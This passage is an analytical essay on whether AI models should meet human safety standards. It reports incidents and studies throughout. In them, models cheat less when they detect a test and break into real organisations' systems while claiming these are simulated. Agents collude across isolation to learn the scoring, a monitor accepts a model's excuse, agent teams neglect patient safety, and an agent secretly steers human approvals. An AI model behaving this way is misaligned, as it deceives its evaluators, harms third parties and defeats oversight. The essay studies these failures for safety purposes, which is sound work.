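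In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The same statement reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the 7 per cent figure would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of nearly five. peralice called the result very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

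OpenAI has noticed the same trend in its models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Besides running fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and while its staff use them, much as airlines screen flight data.

Cheating can spoil tests of ability too. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the task may appear to have a skill it lacks. Cheating by the missile officers at Malmstrom made their test scores unreliable in the same way.

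### Real systems treated as simulations

AI models have mistaken real systems for simulated ones, or claimed to, whereas no airline pilot mistakes a real flight for a simulator session. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each model was doing a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

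In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it discovered its error.

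Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind, because Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned its way towards an answer that let it continue, and that the company had been wrong to infer the model's beliefs from its statements. The Economist once remarked that people's stated reasons are often rationalisations, and the same seems to be true of models.

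Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, so a modest sample of ordinary tests would probably have missed such behaviour. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The behaviour was rare overall only because the situation seldom arose. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent of runs, always after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

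The UK institute had its own incident, in a test where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute then simulated the situation, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for deciding that the people it attacked were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less prominent problems.

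XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better in such tests. The models could be better trained, or they could be better at recognising tests, in which case the improvement might disappear in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, but it means that failing a test is more informative than passing one.

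The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the incident. It restricted internet access, redesigned the tests and began monitoring them in real time, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Unlike a pilot in a simulator check, a frontier model can do real harm during the test itself.

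### A second model as the second person

People cannot read everything a heavily used model writes, so developers often use another model to monitor it. The monitor reviews the first model's actions, its written reasoning or both, and may block an action before it does harm. This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins, its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But one set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the damage was simulated. Crew resource management teaches captains to accept a colleague's sound objections, but a monitor also has to reject unsound excuses.

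Models tend to share mistakes as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

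*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency. Models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and models acting as judges favoured models that resembled them. A monitor from another company therefore gives less protection than one might hope, as do weapons technicians who share the same instructions.

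Copies of a model that are meant to work separately may also coordinate. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that can take actions such as running programs, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. A risk estimate that assumed these agents would act independently would have been far too low.

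### Teams with nobody in charge of safety

Developers also use teams of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget. In another task, they had to rank news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

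The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower teams scored than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
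| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview was the most capable of these models. On average, programs written by its teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than programs written by its single agents. Yet it had the smallest drop of any model on the news task. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent or from the team's behaviour on another task.

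Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it once they knew. Some treated the harm as outside their assigned work. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained the news results less well. Similarly, each team of airmen at Minot assumed that another had checked the warheads.

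Several obvious remedies did not reliably help. The gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work, even in versions that told them to look specifically for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also did not help.

Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable arrangement had both a safety lead and a manager who wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. It usually brought teams close to the level of a single agent, though teams of Opus 4.6 agents were still 8 points behind on the news task. An independent ethics lead had a similar effect on teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals. Airline crews divide up tasks explicitly for the same reason.

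The study's results may not hold for teams that mix models, because each team used a single model and every model came from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The researchers also took a single agent's behaviour as the standard to restore. That standard can be too low, since single agents carried out all the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.

### Inspectors inside the companies

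Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and the NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants. Anthropic compared its own arrangement to the one at banks in October 2026, when it announced that it was giving six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets outsiders study it and publish their conclusions.

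The METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, as Dmytro Sizov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

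OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes one such test, in which Apollo examined GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July 2026. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

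METR had already tried inspecting whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model, which makes it more like a recurrent check than a licensing examination. However, the companies decided which of their confidential information METR could publish. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *Landmark new METR report* (2026), models could begin to operate without permission inside the four companies studied, but were too poor at important steps to do serious damage.

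Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an assessment for which METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. This was roughly 1,100 hours of work, about 12 times as long as an average NRC inspection of a plant's operator training, but the subject was also much bigger. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must largely take METR's word for the conclusion.

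A month before Anthropic announced the terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority of a regulator. METR has disclosed relationships that might require an accountant to decline an audit. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees.

The lack of authority seems the more serious weakness. The NRC could order Peach Bottom to shut down, while METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Publication still puts some pressure on Anthropic. After reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) issued a second review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another if the published version differed in important ways. Legal authority does not guarantee that problems are found, since the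 NRC's resident inspectors had missed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom.

METR's most important judgement so far concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting against their developers' intentions. The report acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and it suspected from unpublished examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

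The NRC reasons similarly when it proposes lighter rules for low-risk reactors. But a reactor's design limits the harm it can do for as long as it exists, whereas AI models are improving twice as fast as before and may soon be capable enough to be dangerous. METR's judgement would then give little reason to trust them.

### What investigators can do with a model

In some respects a model is easier to investigate than a person. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the break-ins, altered the evidence and watched what happened. Nobody could put the KLM captain back at the end of the runway at Tenerife, give him a clearer radio signal and see whether he still took off.

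Mythos 5 mostly continued as the signs that its surroundings were real became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped on its own in the original incident but continued in most reruns, so its restraint may have been luck. An investigator with evidence from only the original incident, as is normal when investigating people, would probably have credited the model with good judgement.

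Developers can also run many copies of a model through the same test. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure rate in that situation below one in 1,000. A pilot with two simulator sessions a year would need 1,500 years to complete 3,000 sessions. But the result applies only to that situation and that version of the model, and it may not apply to real use at all if the model can recognise tests.

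Agents also leave a more complete record of what they did and wrote at work than any employer has of its staff. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found one of the company's four incidents, which had gone unnoticed since January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That was too much text for people to read, so Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan picked out. The search therefore depended on a model that may share the blind spots of the models under investigation.

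Finally, researchers can interpret a little of what happens inside a model. In the Mythos 5 case, this gave weak evidence that the model was sometimes less sure of its claims than it appeared. This somewhat supports Pande's comparison with doctors, but the methods cannot yet establish what a model believed.

Some of these advantages may not last. Written reasoning helps an investigator only if it reflects what the model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening faster than the UK institute had expected.

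## Arguments for and against holding AI to the human standard

Developers can copy an AI model, rerun its decisions and read its written reasoning, but they cannot be sure how it will behave outside a test. Nobody can read a pilot's mind either, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it unfair to ask more of AI than of people. Most of them write about transparency, meaning how well outsiders can find out why a person or an AI system made a decision. Transparency is only one source of assurance, but many of the same arguments apply to safety.

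### The case for equal treatment

In 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that no judge or loan officer could pass this test. A loan officer may form an impression within seconds and prefer a well-dressed applicant to a scruffy one, even if he later gives other reasons. Press coverage of a case seems to sway judges about as much as jurors. When a judge lists the factors behind a sentence, nobody can see how her brain weighed them.

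People normally accept explanations that mention beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends accept that reason without asking what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues want AI systems to give explanations of the same kind. An insurer's program could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. She would then know what counted against her and what she could change, even without an account of the program's inner workings.

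Equal treatment need not be lenient, because in this view the standard should depend on the stakes, whoever makes the decision. For parole or medical screening, Zerilli and colleagues would require certification and regular independent reviews, while a web search engine might need only certification. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines became much more accurate and less biased than people, since there is little point in using a machine that is no better. By that reasoning, regulators could already ask more of driverless taxis than of human drivers, because Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes.

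One explanation for the double standard is that people overrate how well they understand one another. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues tested this in experiments that Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*. Participants read about a human expert or an algorithm judging whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. They thought they understood the expert's method better. When other participants first had to explain how the expert or algorithm would decide, they reported less understanding of both, but the drop was larger for the expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

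People seem to project their own thinking onto other humans. When participants reflected on how they differed from a radiologist, they became less confident that they understood radiologists. Reflecting on how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

The experiments are good evidence that people are wrong to feel they understand human experts. They did not test whether people can predict experts better than they can predict algorithms, which matters more for safety. Someone who assumes a radiologist thinks like her may predict him fairly well, because their brains are alike, even if she cannot explain how he reads a scan.

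### Arguments for a higher standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard because engineers can choose and change how a machine works, whereas nobody designs a person's brain. They argue that people who have more control over a decision-maker have more responsibility for it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Someone could explain its software in terms of beliefs and desires by saying that it believed the nose was too high and decided to push it down. That explanation is useless to an investigator, who needs to know that the software relied on a single sensor.

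Doctors sometimes explain human behaviour by its mechanism too, for instance when a neurological disorder makes a patient swear at strangers. But engineers can often trace a decision through a program, which doctors usually cannot do with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that designers should make algorithms as transparent as is feasible unless the drawbacks are too great.

This argument works best for conventional software like Boeing's. It is weaker for neural networks, because their developers do not choose the individual weights. But the developers are still responsible for selling a technology they cannot explain, as Russell said of his imaginary bird breeders.

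Günther and Kasirzadeh have another argument for such networks. They imagine one that recognises dogs from 1,200 numbers, each representing the colour of a pixel. An intermediate step might calculate

*x*₁⁷ × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅ ÷ *x*₂³

from four of those numbers. No belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. A separate program could produce a plausible reason, such as that the animal has four legs, but nobody could check whether the network had relied on it. The explanations that Zerilli and colleagues consider sufficient might therefore be false.

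This example is partly out of date, because language models can state reasons in ordinary words. But these reasons may be unreliable too, as Anthropic concluded about Mythos 5's claims that its targets were simulated.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Hill is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people, but he objects to what its hidden processes are likely to produce. He argues that human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable, safe and much the same in everyone. No human will decide to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of a machine following its instructions to a disastrous extreme. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals.

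Hill would also distrust a new kind of human that changed as fast as AI and might care as little about other people, so his argument does not favour humans as such. He would see less reason for a double standard if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had watched it for a long time.

However, "safe" is too strong a word for human beings. The Germanwings co-pilot deliberately killed 149 other people. Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients over more than 20 years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, recruited trained scientists and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Some people would like to cause a catastrophe, and a lack of means may stop them more than anything in their brains does.

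Much of Hill's argument holds despite these cases. Long experience shows that mass murderers are rare and that their motives are usually familiar ones, such as despair, revenge or fanaticism. Institutions can plan for dangers they know, as the armed forces do when they forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Nobody has comparable experience of AI models, and a new version can make existing experience out of date. That is a good reason to ask for more evidence about a model than about a person, even if people are less safe than Hill suggests.

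*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that knowledge of social norms makes people easier to understand. A patient can often work out, without being told, why a receptionist let someone else see the doctor first. An AI system may have picked up the same norms from its training data, but an observer cannot assume that it has.

### Living up to one's reasons

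Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, points out that people tend to act in ways that fit the reasons they have given, even if they invented those reasons. He draws on an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

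Philosophers often cite this as proof that people's reasons are unreliable. But when participants later saw the same two faces again, they kept choosing the one they had defended. In a similar experiment with policy statements, many participants still held the switched opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Social pressure also keeps people consistent. If a recruiter rejects one applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will want to know why. Peters contrasts this with a black-box system that predicts reoffending, paired with a separate program that explains its predictions. Suppose the system relies on ethnicity, but the explanation mentions age because the two are correlated. The system will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices the error, whereas an official who had given age as her reason would tend to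 make it her real reason in later cases.

Peters claims only that living up to their stated reasons sometimes makes people more transparent than AI. It does not make their decisions good, since someone can stick to a bad reason. His argument is also about AI explanations that a separate program produces. A language model's own written reasons can affect what it does next, because they become part of the text it is working from. Mythos 5's written arguments that its targets were simulated may have helped it continue its attack. But a new copy starts without those arguments, so it has no earlier statement to live up to.

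### Comparing AI with an institution

Jocelyn Maclure thinks it is a mistake to compare a machine with a lone human mind. Maclure's argument, which Da Silva (2023) details in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that those who hold power over others owe them reasons they could accept. An individual judge may well rationalise, but she works in a system of hearings, written judgments and appeals, which can expose a bad reason wherever it came from. Maclure would therefore legally require organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

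The same is true of professional advice. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* gives the example of a solicitor whose clients rarely ask for every factor behind her advice. They can rely on her because she is qualified, accountable and prepared to justify the advice if asked.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that institutions improve matters as much as this suggests. Appeal courts are reluctant to overrule a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, and the losing side often needs permission to appeal. Groups also don't always insist on good reasons. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if he said he had to make copies, which explained nothing. Brandon Garrett's finding that appeals had overturned few wrongful convictions supports this scepticism. But a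 court system that corrects some mistakes is better than a single judge whom nobody can overrule.

Da Silva accepts that institutions matter and argues that they can vouch for unexplained AI too. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works. They rely on clinical trials, regulators, professional guidelines and the courts, and all of these could assess an AI system that nobody can explain. He imagines a medical tool that has performed well for years on varied groups of patients. A new analysis then gives a strange account of which information the tool relies on. He would investigate but would not take the tool off the market.

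He also warns that explanations can do harm. In one study, healthcare providers were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation when it came with any explanation. By contrast, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* argues that people may make worse decisions with an accurate system if they do not understand its advice. Institutions also typically use explanations to decide what to change after a mistake. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable, nor any trend over time.

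Da Silva mainly defends lower-risk AI, and his lithium example suggests why it would be hard to extend that defence to higher-risk AI. An institution can vouch for something it does not understand only if what it tested behaves like what people will use. The pills in a pharmacy contain the same substance as the pills in the trial, and being in a trial does not change how lithium acts. But a hospital might receive a newer version of a model than the one regulators tested, and a frontier model may recognise a test and behave differently.

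Institutions may also become less independent as they rely more on AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. A company could truthfully record that a human had approved every important decision even if its AI had in effect made most of them. Maclure's comparison would then no longer favour the institution, because its people would mostly be passing on the AI's judgement.

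### Proof against a capable adversary

One can accept everything Zerilli and colleagues say about human minds and still agree with Russell that the most powerful AI systems need proofs. The best argument for requiring proofs is that ordinary evidence of reliability is much weaker when someone is trying to make a system fail.

Suppose a model does something disastrous in response to one prompt in a billion. A million random tests would have about a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the fault. If users sent a million random prompts a day, they would trigger it about once every three years. But an attacker deliberately searching for a dangerous prompt might find one in an afternoon. A proof that no prompt can cause the disaster would cover the attacker's prompts as well.

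The adversary could also be the AI system itself. Controls on people work partly because supervisors are about as clever as the people they supervise. The two-person rule would not work if the second person could not follow the system's plans. A second AI model might share the first one's faults or cooperate with it, and good test results would not be conclusive if the system had recognised the tests. A proof that no sequence of actions can get past a control would hold however clever the system was, so nobody would have to outwit it.

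The main reply is that a proof covers only what somebody has specified, and an adversary will look for whatever they left out. Researchers had correctly proved that when two Wi-Fi devices agree on an encryption key, the key stays secret, but their proof did not cover a device installing the same key twice. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could trick a device into doing this, and could then decrypt some of its traffic without learning the key.

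A specification for a general-purpose model would leave out much more. Nobody can define mathematically which sequences of words would help a terrorist. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters such as Chernobyl, adds that a system can fail because of how its parts interact, even when every part meets its specification.

Proofs about a model's surroundings are more realistic. Engineers could try to prove that a sealed computer cannot send data to the internet, or that a shutdown command always works, whatever model is running. These properties are much easier to define than good behaviour. But such a proof only applies if somebody sets up the real equipment as the proof assumes. A configuration error made the break-ins by Anthropic's models possible, so a proof about a correctly configured system would not have stopped them. Most models also have to affect the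 outside world to be useful, if only by giving advice that people follow.

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban for now. A ban would be excessive for software that renews prescriptions, but it is a serious option for a system that could cause human extinction.

### Competence and intent

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. For a driverless taxi, the main question is whether it can drive, because nobody has found evidence that such cars crash on purpose. A regulator can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, so the case for holding it to the human standard is strong.

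The case for the human standard is much weaker for an AI agent that helps to build its own successor. The worry is that the agent may misuse its access, even if it is perfectly competent. An employer could check a person in that position against a list of known warning signs, such as large debts. No such list exists for models, so the employer would learn much less from an equally thorough check on a model.

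*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that only the quality of the reasons for a decision should matter in law, whether or not there is a motive behind them. This is persuasive when somebody reviews each decision, as an appeal court does, but less so when an employer has to decide whom to trust with actions nobody will review. Aldrich Ames, for example, gave explanations that satisfied a polygraph examiner while he was selling secrets.

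### The size of the harm

Zerilli and colleagues say that standards should rise with the stakes, and this alone could justify very strict rules for powerful AI. Suppose a regulator accepts one crash that kills 200 people in every ten million flights. To keep the expected deaths per use the same, a failure that killed two million people would have to be 10,000 times rarer, or one in every 100 billion uses. Aviation also became safe partly because people investigated crashes and learned from them, which would be impossible after a failure that killed everyone.

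According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and some new uses have no accident record from which to derive one. The paper proposes setting the rates through public debate, after which engineers would turn them into technical standards.

The human standard is a poor guide for AI when the stakes are highest. The US president can order a nuclear attack without passing any psychological test. Giving an AI system similar power on similar terms would be equal treatment, but reckless, and the comparison is a better argument for controls on presidents than for trusting AI systems.

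### Shared failures and sanctions

Two equally reliable groups can pose different risks if failures are independent in one group but not in the other. Suppose one person in 100,000 would sabotage an employer, and there is also a one in 100,000 chance that a particular AI model would. A company with 1,000 employees has about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one saboteur, whom the other employees might stop. A company that runs 1,000 copies of the model has a one in 100,000 chance of sabotage, but every copy would then be a saboteur. The expected number of saboteurs is 0.01 in both companies, but the company with human staff is much more likely to survive sabotage if it happens.

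Zerilli and colleagues note that some human decisions also have a very wide reach, such as a supreme court ruling that binds a whole country. But the court publishes its ruling, and lower courts apply it case by case, whereas a fault in a model can take effect everywhere at once.

They also reply to the argument that AI needs stricter rules because nobody can punish it. They argue that people need the threat of dismissal or prison because greed and other motives lead them to misbehave, whereas a machine has no such motives. Their reply was more plausible in 2018, when the typical example was a program that scored loan applications. Since then, AI agents have cheated in tests and broken into other organisations' computers to complete a task, although nobody had bribed them and they had no grudge.

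Sanctions do not restrain every human either. The threat of prison did not deter the Germanwings co-pilot, who intended to die. But sanctions do restrain most people most of the time, even when nobody is watching, because people can never be sure they won't be found out later. Claude Fable 5.2's better behaviour when its instructions mentioned a benchmark looks like deterrence, but it gives little protection if the model cheats whenever it sees no sign of a test. A government can fine the developer instead, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the company still has to work out how to make the model behave.
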